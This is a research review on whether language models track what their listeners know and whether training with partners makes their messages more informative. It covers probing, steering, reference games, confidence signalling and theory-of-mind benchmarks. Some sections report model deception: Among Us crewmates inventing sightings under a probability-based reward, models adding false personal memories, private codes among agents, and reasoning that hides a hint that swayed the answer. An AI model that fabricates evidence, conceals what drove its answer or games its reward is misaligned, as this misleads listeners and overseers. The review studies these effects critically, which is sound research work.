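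Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a classifier that only counted short sequences in the text of the conversations did about as well as the probes, at 92–98%. The language models had written the conversations to reveal the user's attributes, so a probe could score well by detecting the same words in the activations. The probes' scores therefore don't show whether the model represents its user.

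Garg's criticism doesn't cover the second half of the experiment, in which Chen and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one type of user or its opposite while it answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then read each pair of answers and matched them to the right types of user on 93–100% of the 30 questions for each attribute. In one case, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a push towards low social class it claimed there were no direct flights.

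So these activations can affect what the model writes to someone. But the researchers chose a strength that worked, so the result doesn't show that the model normally uses the activations this way. A listener model also needs to represent what someone knows in a particular situation, and these attributes reveal little about that. Telling poorer users that direct flights don't exist is stereotyping, and nobody's age or gender determines whether they know that server 3 is in the middle of a backup. Education is more relevant, but still a weak guide to what someone knows in a given situation. Chen and colleagues also studied only a chat model, so their results can't show whether these representations came from pretraining.

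*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes an edit more closely related to what the reader knows. Adding an "expertise vector" to the activations of three instruction-tuned models raised the reading level of their answers, and subtracting it lowered the level. The models could have been adjusting to a more or less expert reader, but they could also have been imitating a more or less expert writer, so the reading level alone doesn't show that a model is tracking its reader.

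### Two characters with different beliefs

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of what particular people believe. They used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a jug with oat milk. A colleague replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers trained probes to detect whether a statement about the milk was true, and whether Noor would believe it. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes on many of the attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between words) could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance on what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

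Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations in the direction that marks a statement as believed by the character but false. They did the same in a second chat model, DeepSeek 7B. The figures are accuracy on questions about what the character believes, before and after the change.

| Model | Character saw the swap | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95% → 85% | 33% → 66% | 31% → 58% |
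| DeepSeek 7B | 73% → 63% | 47% → 74% | 37% → 38% |

Pushing in random directions had almost no effect. The last column is the most informative, because a model that always answered as if the character had missed the swap would do well on one version and fail the other. Mistral got much better at telling the two versions apart, while DeepSeek mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. The direction that Zhu and colleagues found also improved answers about what a character who missed the change would do next, but by less, from 30% to 40% for Mistral.

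*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) identifies some of the steps a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, uses to answer such questions. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model appears to label each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second, and to store the three labels together at the word for the drink. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their labels to find the label of the right drink, then uses that label to find the word. If the story mentions that one character can see the other, the model also retrieves what the other character did.

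To test this account, the researchers copied activations from one story into another. Suppose the correct answer in the original story is "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and the correct answer in the other story is "tea", the first drink mentioned. If the activations copied from the other story contain the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If they contain only the label "first drink", it should output "beer", the first drink in the original story. The model output "beer" when the copied activations came from layers 34 to 52 and "tea" when they came from layers after 56. This is good evidence that the model follows a procedure and doesn't just associate words, although the main experiments used 80 simple stories that it already answered correctly.

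*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that attention heads also separate characters' perspectives in models that process video. But in all three studies, the models answered questions about characters and did not have to write anything for them to read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, warns that models that correctly predict what someone believes do not always act accordingly.

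All of these models had also had instruction training, so the studies can't show when the representations appeared. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed two families of models through training. They used 192 short passages in which one character moves an object while another either watches or doesn't, and measured where the model predicted the second character would look.

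Pythia models of every size, trained on roughly a tenth as much text, stayed at chance. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved late in pretraining. But at the end of the main pretraining stage, they did better than chance on false beliefs only when the last sentence said where the character "thinks" the object is. They did worse than chance when it only described the character going to look for the object. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO then markedly improved the 13-billion-parameter model on this second kind of passage.

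This suggests that pretraining supplied part of the ability. Later training added to it or brought out more of it, even though no partner's understanding affected the reward. That fits poorly with both the claim that only partner training can help and the claim that pretraining supplies the whole ability. The ability was also fragile. The word "thinks" made the models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character who had watched the move, and the larger OLMo model sometimes attributed one to the character who had moved the object.

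### Looking for the good message before training

Researchers can test the elicitation thesis without looking inside a model. If training only brings out an ability, the original model should already produce good messages some of the time, and a prompt or a little training should make them common, whereas if training teaches the ability, good messages should be missing beforehand. Private codes should also be less likely if training only brings out the ability, because agents that need only brief training have less time to drift into them.

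Suppose the original model writes the right message with probability $p$. The chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right is $1-(1-p)^k$. For agent A and the failed server, that gives:

| Samples | Writes "restart server 3" 5% of the time | Writes it 0.1% of the time | Names one of the four servers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 94% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% | Over 99% |
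| 1,000 | Over 99% | 63% | Over 99% |

The test can mislead. In the last column, a speaker that guesses a server without ever reading the log gets the best result, because whoever picks the winning sample supplies the missing information. A fair test would repeat the sampling with a log of a different failure and check that the samples change accordingly.

Testing for a listener model requires repeating the same check with a different B. Suppose the original model writes "restart server 3" in 5% of samples and "wait for the backup to finish" in another 5%, whatever B can already see. The best of 50 samples will then suit either version of B 92% of the time, but all the knowledge of B comes from whoever picks the sample. If the model writes the backup message four times as often when B can already see which server failed as when B can't, it is somewhat sensitive to its listener, and training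 could strengthen that sensitivity.

Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment with cartoon scenes comes close to a sampling test. People understood a speaker that chose among a frozen model's captions better than they understood the frozen model alone, so the frozen model could already produce captions that were clearer than its usual ones. But a separate trained component estimated how a listener would respond to each caption. The result is therefore evidence that pretraining supplied the messages, but not that it supplied the listener model.

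Eliciting an ability is also harder to distinguish from teaching it when messages are long. If a good report needs 20 particular tokens and the original model gives each a 50% chance, it writes the whole report about once in a million attempts. If training raises each chance to 95%, the model writes the report 36% of the time. Sampling from the original model would suggest that it lacked the ability, even though it already had a 50% chance of getting each token right.

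Prompting is an easier test, and its results differ by task. In one study that Andreas describes, a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. *BASIS* (2026) reports that models generally give users better solutions when prompted to work out the user's beliefs first, so they don't seem to make full use of this ability by default. GPT-4 and two other models shortened their descriptions for a familiar partner once Hua and Artzi told them exactly how to do it.

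Knowing when to ask for clarification seems harder to bring out with a prompt, judging by the results for GPT-3.5 and for the prompted assistant in the CollabLLM study.

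## Whether training with partners makes messages more informative

A pretrained model may contain some information about what its readers know but use little of it when writing. Several groups have tried to change that by training language models on whether a listener succeeds, with mostly encouraging results. But a team's score can rise without its members exchanging any information, so it helps to check first whether communication is useful for the task.

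The check is how well the listener could do without the message. If the listener's best average reward is $V_0$ without a message and $V_1$ with the best possible one, communication can add at most

$$V_1 - V_0.$$

In the failed server task, this difference is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If B could also read the log, the difference would be zero, and training would not reward A for a clearer message.

### Teams with nothing to tell each other

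Liu and colleagues train pairs of models with MAGRPO, which gives both models the same reward for their combined output. In one task, two small Qwen models each read the same Reddit post in full, and one writes a brief summary while the other writes a detailed one. The reward depends on the lengths of the summaries, how much vocabulary they share and how many transition words they contain. An untrained pair scored 23% and the trained pair 95%, mostly because the trained summaries were the right lengths. Neither model reads the other's summary, so this gain isn't evidence about communication.

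Their programming task gives less clear evidence. Two coding models receive the same problem, and one writes a helper function while the other writes a main function that can call it. Knowing what the helper function does would help the main coder, but in the basic version the models can't exchange messages. On problems chosen because they divide well, training raised the share of tests passed from 40% to 71%. Letting an untrained main coder read the helper's code before writing its own raised the share only to 55%. Training seems to have helped the models coordinate without messages by teaching each what to expect from the other, and the main coder often added a fallback in case the helper function failed.

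### Describing pictures to people

In a reference game, the speaker has something to tell the listener because only the speaker knows which image is the target. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained models on the repeated version of the game. Chat models had earlier failed to shorten their descriptions in this version unless Hua and Artzi told them exactly how. Both players see the same four images and the record of earlier rounds, and each image comes up five times.

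The speaker was Gemma 3 12B with pretraining but no chat training. In each training round, it wrote four candidate descriptions, and a fixed listener model guessed the target from each. The researchers found the shortest description that led the listener to the target and trained the speaker to prefer it to every candidate that was longer or had failed. They also trained one version on success alone and another on the number of words alone.

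Suppose the four candidates have 8, 3, 2 and 1 words, and the listener understands only the two longest. The combined rule ranks the three-word description first. Success alone ranks both working descriptions above both failures but ranks the eight-word and three-word descriptions equally. Brevity alone ranks the single word first, and in four of its six comparisons a description that failed beats one that worked. Consistent with this, the speaker trained on brevity alone left its listener, GPT-5-mini, close to guessing at photographs.

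The researchers tested the other speakers with people, who played 126 games with photographs and 120 with tangrams, abstract shapes with no obvious names. Over a game with photographs, the speaker trained on success and cost shortened its messages by 41% while people's success rose by 16%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and people's success rose by 27%. The speaker trained on success alone was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and did not get shorter. The chat version of Gemma 3 12B also described photographs successfully, but it neither shortened its descriptions nor settled on particular words. By the last round for each image, people responded faster to the speaker trained on success and cost than to any of the comparison models.

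Adding a penalty made the messages more efficient, and rewarding success alone made them more reliable. Which counts as "more informative" depends on whether one measures information per message or per word. When asked, people who played with photographs didn't clearly prefer one speaker to another. The effect also varied with the model. After the same training, messages from Pixtral, another pretrained model, became only about 13% shorter over a game with GPT-5-mini.

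The training compared only descriptions written for the same round, so it never directly rewarded the speaker for saying less than it had in an earlier round. Short descriptions started to win these comparisons later in the game because the listener had already seen the longer ones. In one game, the speaker stopped mentioning the kites in a photograph because another photograph in the set also showed kites.

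This is some evidence that the speaker's messages change with what the listener knows. But a speaker that had learned to say a little less each time would behave similarly. To distinguish these explanations, one could replace the listener halfway through, tell the speaker, and see whether it goes back to longer descriptions. The test with people is stronger evidence that the messages work with a new listener, since the speaker had trained only with a model.

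### When the listener forgives bad writing

Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, had less success with a task in which the speaker and listener also each have information the other lacks. The speaker summarises a passage without knowing what question the listener will be asked about it. The listener answers using the summary, without seeing the passage, and the speaker's reward is how closely that answer matches the right one. The researchers hoped this would improve the speaker's grammar, much as children may learn from whether other people understand them.

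When trained with partners, a model that had only a little pretraining never increased its reward in any of four runs and soon produced nonsense. A fully pretrained model, T5-small, did increase its reward, but neither of two measures of grammar improved. One of these measures, which tests whether the model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, put T5-small near chance even before the training, so it may have been poor at detecting small gains.

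The null result concerns grammar. The listener did answer more questions correctly, mainly because the speaker said more. The speaker's summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70%, which is closer to copying it. This matches what Vaduguru and colleagues found when they rewarded only success.

Stöpler and colleagues also tried penalising length. For a summary $s$ of a passage $c$, the score was

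$$(1-\lambda)\,R - \lambda\,\frac{|s|}{|c|},$$

where $R$ is the quality of the listener's answer and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a summary half as long as the passage raises $R$ from 0.2 to 0.6. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the summary is worth 0.31 more than saying nothing. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it is worth 0.05 less, so the speaker does better by staying silent. In the experiment, with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or above, both the length of the summaries and the quality of the answers fell below where they had started. Vaduguru and colleagues avoided this problem because their rule never preferred a short failure to a longer success.

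Under the length penalty, the speaker also dropped small words such as "the" and "of". Before any training, the researchers had removed such words from the original passages and found that the listener's answers got only slightly worse, whereas scrambling the word order or deleting whole stretches did more harm. The speaker could therefore shorten its messages this way without making the answers much worse. Penalizing text to which the listener assigned low probability, instead of penalizing length, largely prevented this telegraphic style.

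This small experiment used a 60-million-parameter model and only 240 training steps, and the researchers list several changes that might improve the results. Still, it suggests that training with a partner improves only the parts of a message that affect the partner's success. A more demanding listener might therefore help more than longer training.

### Listeners who see different things

In *Know your audience*, Singh, Ding and colleagues (2023) gave the speaker two listeners at once. The speaker describes an image, and each listener tries to pick it out from four. One listener sees the images normally, while the other sees them in grey, blurred, or cropped to one corner. The speaker earns a reward when the first listener is right and the second is wrong. Training updates only a small part of the speaker and neither listener.

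The speaker learned to exploit the difference. When the second listener saw only grey, the speaker described clothes by their colour. When the second listener saw only the top-right corner, the speaker described what was in the bottom-left. The gap between the listeners' accuracies measures how well this worked when the second listener saw grey:

| Speaker | Gap, coloured clothing | Gap, photographs |
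|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 points | Under 1 point |
| Best prompt tried | 17 points | 2 points |
| After training | 42 points | 16 points |

A larger gap between the listeners doesn't mean the messages became more informative. With photographs, both listeners ended up far less accurate than at the start, because a caption such as "red and white" often fits several pictures. The speaker was rewarded for telling one listener something the other couldn't use, and it left out a lot of useful detail to do so.

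When the researchers instead rewarded the accuracy of a single listener, the speaker used more colour words and named more of the clothes correctly. This result is more relevant to ordinary communication. The speaker also named both items more often when an image had two, but it never learned to leave out what a particular listener couldn't see.

The experiment suggests that speakers can adapt to their listeners but doesn't show one doing so. Each pair of listeners had its own speaker, which trained over thousands of rounds and could have learned a fixed rule such as "name the colour". To show that a speaker models its listeners, one speaker would have to work with both kinds of pair and change its descriptions when it gets some sign of which pair it has. The researchers didn't test the captions with people.

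They made one comparison that bears directly on whether it matters that someone has to act on the message. They replaced the listeners' choices with a score for how well the caption matched the target image, with no other images to choose from. The speaker still earned its reward from the difference between the two listeners. In three of the four settings, this worked less well than making the listeners choose, but it worked better in the fourth, where one listener saw blurred images. When one listener saw images in grey, the speaker tended to name the same colour for every image, which raised the score without identifying any of them.

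### Telling a listener how sure to be

A listener that doesn't know the answer to a question needs to know how much to trust the answer it gets. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to convey this. The speaker answers trivia questions in a few sentences, and a listener model accepts or rejects each answer. The researchers remove the answer from the reply before the listener sees it, so the listener must judge by how confident the reply sounds. Training treats accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one as equally good, rejecting a right answer as worse, and accepting a wrong one as worst.

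They sampled ten replies to each of 10,000 questions and trained several models on about 14,000 resulting preferences. People who then judged answers to 100 questions accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from a trained model, without rejecting significantly more right ones. The trained models hedged more when they were likely to be wrong and sometimes said that they didn't know.

To illustrate how much such a change could matter, suppose that half of a model's answers are right and that people accept 80% of the right ones. If they also accept 60% of the wrong ones, their decisions carry about 0.03 bits of information about whether an answer is right. If they accept only 32% of the wrong ones, a 47% reduction, that rises to about 0.18 bits. The model's messages would then be much more informative about its reliability, even if it answered no more trivia questions correctly.

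The listener never sees the answer, so it has to decide from the rest of the reply and can't succeed by judging the answer itself. The result with people also shows that the signals work for new listeners. But every listener in training had the same job and was told to ignore what it knew, so the speaker had no reason to adapt to listeners who know different things. The reward also doesn't distinguish honest signs of confidence from invented ones. Before training, models often added false personal memories, such as having seen a film at the cinema, and a reply with such a memory would still earn the full reward if its answer was right.

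Eisenstein and colleagues designed a question-answering game in which confidence is useful to the group, instead of deciding themselves which expressions of confidence were right. The game has an asker, a Wikipedia helper and a PubMed helper, all copies of Gemma 2 9B.

After training, the researchers removed the partners and tested the model alone, with one search tool at a time. They compared it with the same model given only examples in its prompt, and with a version trained on labels to answer when it was likely to be right and hedge otherwise. The scores below measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, and the percentages show how often the model searched.

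| Tool and questions | Prompt only | Trained with partners | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, biomedical | 0.58 (98%) | 0.57 (23%) | 0.57 (18%) |
| PubMed, general knowledge | 0.11 (98%) | 0.24 (19%) | 0.24 (4%) |
| Wikipedia, biomedical | 0.42 (97%) | 0.54 (18%) | 0.54 (14%) |
| Wikipedia, general knowledge | 0.34 (over 99%) | 0.32 (48%) | 0.29 (19%) |
| Wikipedia, new set of obscure questions | 0.52 (99%) | 0.43 (36%) | 0.37 (13%) |

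Training with partners mostly taught the model not to search when searching would not help. The model lost some accuracy on the obscure questions, where searching nearly every time worked best. The version trained on labels searched even less, which lowered its accuracy on those questions. Training on labels was slightly better at teaching the model when to answer confidently and when to hedge. So partners weren't necessary for teaching this skill, though training with them taught it without anyone labelling individual actions.

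Better evidence about communication comes from a comparison in which the researchers repeated the training but told the asker which helper had which tool. An asker that knows this can choose the PubMed helper for a medical question without looking at its confidence, so a helper has less reason to express confidence accurately. As the researchers predicted, the model's choice to answer or hedge became a much less reliable sign of whether it was right. The only change was how much the asker already knew, so this is good evidence that the need to inform someone shaped the messages.

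The researchers didn't scramble the confidence labels or test them on people. But they found that even before training, an asker that received one confident answer and one hedged answer passed on the confident one 80% of the time, so the labels probably influenced its choice. The test without partners shows that the model learned something about its own knowledge and tools. A good speaker needs this, but the test doesn't show whether the model's messages inform a listener, because the model worked alone.

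### Moving beliefs is not the same as informing

Players in the Among Us experiment often have different information. They see only what happens in their own room, and nothing while doing a task, so one crewmate may have seen the murder while another was across the map. Sarkar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to play as the crewmates, with separate rewards or losses for speaking and listening.

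Before training, the model won less than 20% of its games, as did a 7-billion-parameter version. Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded winning and completing tasks raised the win rate significantly, and the full method doubled that higher rate. Against imposters trained to beat them, the crewmates still won between 51% and 56% of games.

Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from training models to listen. Adding the reward for speaking made a relatively small further difference. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that training models to listen also made discussions more useful, because the models were already sharing their suspicions. But this training also taught crewmates to recognise the imposter from what they had seen themselves. A crewmate that saw a murder and learned to vote for the murderer would win more often even without any discussion.

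Replacing the messages with ones from another game would show how much of the improvement depended on communication. The researchers report that naming a player generally makes the others more likely to vote against that player. That doesn't show how much this influence on votes contributes to winning, or how much of it is justified.

Suppose a listener starts with three equally likely suspects. The speaker thinks Green is the imposter and has a 50% chance of being right. If it says "I suspect Green", the listener, knowing how reliable such suspicions are, raises its belief in Green's guilt to 50%. If it falsely says "I saw Green do it", the listener believes it and goes to 90%. In each case, the other two suspects split what remains, and if Green is innocent, either of them is equally likely to be guilty. The speaker's average reward depends on how the researchers measure the change in the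 listener's belief in the real imposter:

| Message | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| "I suspect Green" | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| "I saw Green do it" | +0.14 | −0.45 |

The speaker always names the player it suspects, so both messages carry the same information about who the imposter is. But Sarkar and colleagues based the reward on the change in the probability that the listener assigns to the real imposter, which rewards the lie more than three times as much as the honest message. A reward based on the change in the logarithm of that probability would penalize the lie, because the listener almost rules out the real imposter in the half of cases where the speaker is wrong. The choice of reward could help explain why crewmates invented evidence, although the researchers didn't test this. Even with the logarithm, a speaker that was certain of Green's guilt would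 still gain by inventing a sighting.

Listeners may also adjust. Their own training does use the logarithm, which penalises them heavily for confident mistakes. If crewmates often claim to have seen things they haven't, listeners that train with them should learn to treat "I saw Green do it" as meaning "I suspect Green". The group would then be using ordinary English as a private code. The claim would be informative to its members, but a newcomer who took it literally would be too confident. Sarkar and colleagues kept one crewmate fixed during this training, so at least one listener could not adjust in this way.

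### Reasoning that other models can follow

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat the reasoning a model writes before its answer as the message. They cut a speaker model's reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines, and three listener models each continue from every cut to an answer of their own. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the same answer as the speaker, whether or not it is correct. The project extends the work on confidence, and Stengel-Eskin, a co-author, included faithful reasoning among the skills he described in his talk.

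The information asymmetry is weaker here than in the other games because the listeners see the question and are about as capable as the speaker, though they don't see the speaker's answer. On an easy problem, they would all give the same answer whatever the reasoning contained. If a listener agrees with the speaker 80% of the time after seeing only the question, clearer reasoning can raise agreement by at most 20 percentage points. Subtracting this baseline agreement from the reward would focus the training on what the reasoning contributes.

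To test whether the reasoning was faithful, the researchers added a hint to each question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. These are plain averages of the published results for Qwen3-14B over four sets of problems:

| Training | Correct answers | Mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
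| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Listeners' agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| Agreement, then separate training on answers | 53.0% | 68.4% |

Training on agreement made the model more open about the hint but less accurate, while training on correct answers did the opposite. The two-stage method kept much of both gains. Combining the rewards worked badly, which the researchers attribute to conflict between the two rewards. The weights may also have contributed, because the published formula gives up to nine points for agreement across three listeners and three cuts, but only three for a correct answer. A wrong answer that every listener reaches therefore scores three times as much as a right one that none of them reaches.

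Sivakumaran and colleagues also report that the reasoning became shorter and easier to read, and that the gains were smaller without several different listeners. This is some evidence against the worry about private codes, though the listeners included the model the speaker started from. Mentioning a hint is closer to being honest than to informing the listener, who could already see the hint in the question. Giving listeners the reasoning without the question would test more directly how much they learn from it.

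### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares chat training with partner training using the same data and compute. Vaduguru and colleagues come closest, because their speaker and the chat model start from the same pretrained model. But Google trained the chat model on other data and for many purposes, and nobody trained it to play the game. An improvement over it might therefore come from practice at describing images, the penalty on length, or having a listener.

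Other experiments have closer controls, but they don't compare training with a partner to training on raters' preferences, which chat training relies on heavily. Sivakumaran and colleagues used the same model, questions and learning algorithm to train for agreement and for correctness. Eisenstein and colleagues compared partners with labels for individual actions. In both cases, the alternative to a partner was a signal based on the correct answer. Singh and colleagues changed only whether listeners chose an image or scored a caption, but the scores measured how well the caption matched the image, not how helpful a reply seemed.

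The picture game would suit this comparison. For each set of four candidate descriptions, a listener could pick an image based on each description, and a rater could rank the four by quality. One copy of the speaker could then train on preferences from the listener and another on an equal number from the rater, with the same penalty for length. Matching compute takes some care because partners can use a lot of it. Sivakumaran and colleagues' experiment requires nine listener runs for each piece of reasoning, and a fair test would let the rater-trained copy use that extra compute for more or better ratings.

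## Whether reinforcement learning teaches reasoning about beliefs or shortcuts

A speaker that always names the failed server can get the full reward without modeling what the listener knows, as long as every listener lacks that fact. Its messages will differ from those of a speaker that does model the listener only when the listener's knowledge changes.

Suppose a server can fail in two ways. It may have crashed and need a restart, or its disk may be full and need clearing. Some listeners can see the kind of fault but not which server has it. Others already know the number but not the fault, so "server 3" tells them nothing and they choose the right repair half the time. A correct repair earns 1, and each fact in the message costs 0.1. The speaker's average reward is then:

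| Speaker | 95% of listeners lack the number, 5% lack the fault | Half lack each |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the server | 0.875 | 0.65 |
| Always gives both facts | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gives the fact the listener lacks | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When nearly all listeners lack the number, tracking what they know earns only 0.025 more than the habit, so training does little to reward learning this. With an even mix of listeners, the habit earns much less. If there were no penalty for stating facts, a speaker could earn the full reward from every listener by always giving both, without tracking what any of them knew.

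A learned rule such as "if B mentions a number, name the fault" could also earn the top score in the table, but it fails when B writes, "Server 2 is down, what's wrong with it?" That number is wrong, so A has to notice that B believes something false.

### The popcorn bag

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to study this ability, which is part of what they call theory of mind. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the reader is asked what that person thinks is inside. The right answer is "chocolate". A reader who answers "popcorn" has confused their own knowledge with the character's.

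A model can also get this right by repeating the label. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if the character still believed the label. As with Noor and the oat milk, a convincing test needs two versions of the story, one in which the character is wrong and one in which they know the truth.

The opposite shortcut is to report what is true, regardless of what the character knows. All the pretrained models that Rivière and colleagues tested did best when the character knew as much as the reader, which is the pattern this shortcut would produce.

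### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two groups have asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to answer such questions properly. Both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small chat model, had it reason in writing before answering, and rewarded it for correct answers and for using the required format.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained seven models, one on each possible combination of three collections of questions. Hi-ToM has stories built from templates, in which people enter and leave rooms and move objects. FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM has stories designed to be difficult for language models. Sarangi and Salam tested all seven models on a fourth collection, OpenToM, which they had kept out of training. The untrained model scored 59.2% on OpenToM when it reasoned before answering.

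| Trained on | Score on that collection, before and after | Score on OpenToM afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 44.4% → 82.9% | 59.9% |
| FANToM | 27.0% → 91.5% | 59.9% |
| ExploreToM | 57.5% → 85.1% | 60.0% |

Training on combinations made little difference, and all seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM. The skill didn't even carry over to a new kind of question about similar material. The model trained on FANToM's false-belief questions fell from 43.0% to 40.9% at listing which people in a conversation knew something.

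The results on Hi-ToM are the clearest sign of a shortcut. A first-order question in Hi-ToM is "Where does Anna think the beans are?", a second-order question is "Where does Anna think Ben thinks they are?", and each higher order adds another person's belief. A model that worked through each belief in turn should find higher orders harder. The untrained model got 66% of first-order questions right and 34% of fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, the model did better the higher the order, scoring 73%, 78%, 87% and then 94% on the fourth, which it had never practised. Training on fourth-order questions alone cut its first-order score to 35%.

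Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a rule that explains this pattern. For a question that begins "Where does Anna think…", the rule gives the beans' location when Anna left the room and ignores everybody else. If Anna left first, this answer is correct, because everyone else was still there when she last saw the beans. The rule answers 95% of Hi-ToM questions correctly, including 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

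They found it while auditing eight collections of questions for shortcuts. They showed a language model a small sample of questions and asked it to suggest rules that might give away the answers. They then turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the same collection. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. They separately measured how well surface features, such as the length of an answer option, predicted the correct option.

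Four collections failed, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had trained on. In ExploreToM, 58% of the questions ask which room something is in, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story answers 98% of them correctly. Naming the last container mentioned answers 72% of the remaining questions correctly, so the two rules together score 87%. In FANToM, the answer to "Does this person know…?" is usually "yes" if the person's name appears in the relevant excerpt.

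The other four collections passed, and Zhong and colleagues used them for their main experiments. After training on OpenToM, the model's score on it rose from 46% to 89%. They then made small changes to the stories that reversed the correct answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". They compared the model with one trained through supervised fine-tuning to give the correct answers directly.

| Training on OpenToM | Original stories | Altered stories |
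|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 83% | 66% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89% | 81% |

If a model gets a share $a$ of the original stories right and a share $b$ of the altered ones, it must get at least $a + b - 1$ of the pairs right in both versions. Dividing by $a$ gives the smallest possible share of its original successes that survived the change:

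$$\frac{a + b - 1}{a}.$$

This is 79% for the model that reasons and 59% for the one that doesn't, so the first model depends less on cues that stay the same when the answer changes. But changing "like" to "dislike" mostly tests whether the model tracks what a character wants, and a speaker also needs to track what its listener knows.

Reasoning helped most with nested beliefs. On OpenToM's first-order questions, the two trained models did equally well, but on second-order questions the one that reasoned scored 10 points higher. On ToMATO, another collection that passed the audit, its lead was only 1.3 points on questions about beliefs and 2.8 points on questions about knowledge.

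### Model size, data or method

Both groups trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to reason before answering, so neither model size nor that training can explain the disagreement.

The results also conflict less than the titles suggest. Zhong and colleagues' model scored 89% on OpenToM and Sarangi and Salam's models about 60%, but only Zhong and colleagues' model had been trained on OpenToM. The disagreement is about whether training on one collection helps with another. After training on OpenToM, Zhong and colleagues' model improved by 2.9 points on ToMATO, from 67.5% to 70.4%, and by 9 points on ExploreToM. Sarangi and Salam's best model improved by 2.6 points on OpenToM. They reasonably treated this as no real change, since a difference of that size on about 600 questions could be chance. The 9-point gain is larger, but ExploreToM failed the audit, and a model could improve on it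 by using the collection's shortcuts more consistently.

Zhong and colleagues also trained on ExploreToM with their own method, and the result is the best evidence that the data matter. The model's score on ExploreToM rose from 62% to 94%, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 44% to 35%. ExploreToM is flawed, and when they trained the same model with the same method on a clean collection, it got somewhat better elsewhere. The two versions were tested on different benchmarks, though, and testing both on ToMATO would have been fairer.

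The groups' training settings also differed. Zhong and colleagues used about 2,800 training questions from OpenToM, compared with 900 from each of Sarangi and Salam's collections. They also used a different learning algorithm and a learning rate 40 times as high, so each update could change the model more. The difference in training data probably explains most of the difference in transfer, but nobody has repeated Sarangi and Salam's test with only the training data changed.

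In Zhong and colleagues' study, a model trained with reinforcement learning but without written reasoning scored 79% on OpenToM, below the 83% from supervised fine-tuning, so the reward did not help by itself. They didn't test supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of good reasoning, so it is unclear whether the model needed reinforcement learning or just needed to learn to reason through the story.

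### More reliable, or able to do something new?

If a model already solves a task some of the time, training may only make it succeed more often. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, favour this explanation for models trained to reason. They gave several such models standard psychological tests, which the models passed almost perfectly, and new stories based on Ullman's alterations. Claude's published scores on the new stories average 71% of the available marks with reasoning on and 50% with it off. Without reasoning, it sometimes gave the wrong answer and corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

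As with the 20-token report, greater reliability can look like a new ability here. FANToM gives credit only if a model answers every question in a set about a conversation correctly. If a set has five independent questions, raising accuracy on each from 80% to 95% increases the score from 33% to 77%. That would fit the idea that pretraining supplies the ability and later training makes it more reliable. But switching off Claude's reasoning doesn't undo its later training, so comparing Claude with and without reasoning can't show what it could do before that training.

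Nearly every model failed on two kinds of altered story. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes home, he should see the flower at once because it is in plain view. In its reasoning, Claude predicted that he would look on the chest and called the story "a classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues think models fail here because the stories require picturing the scene. Claude's remark also fits a simpler explanation, that it recognised a familiar type of puzzle and gave the usual answer. The set of stories was small. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) also cites evidence that people fail some altered false-belief tasks.

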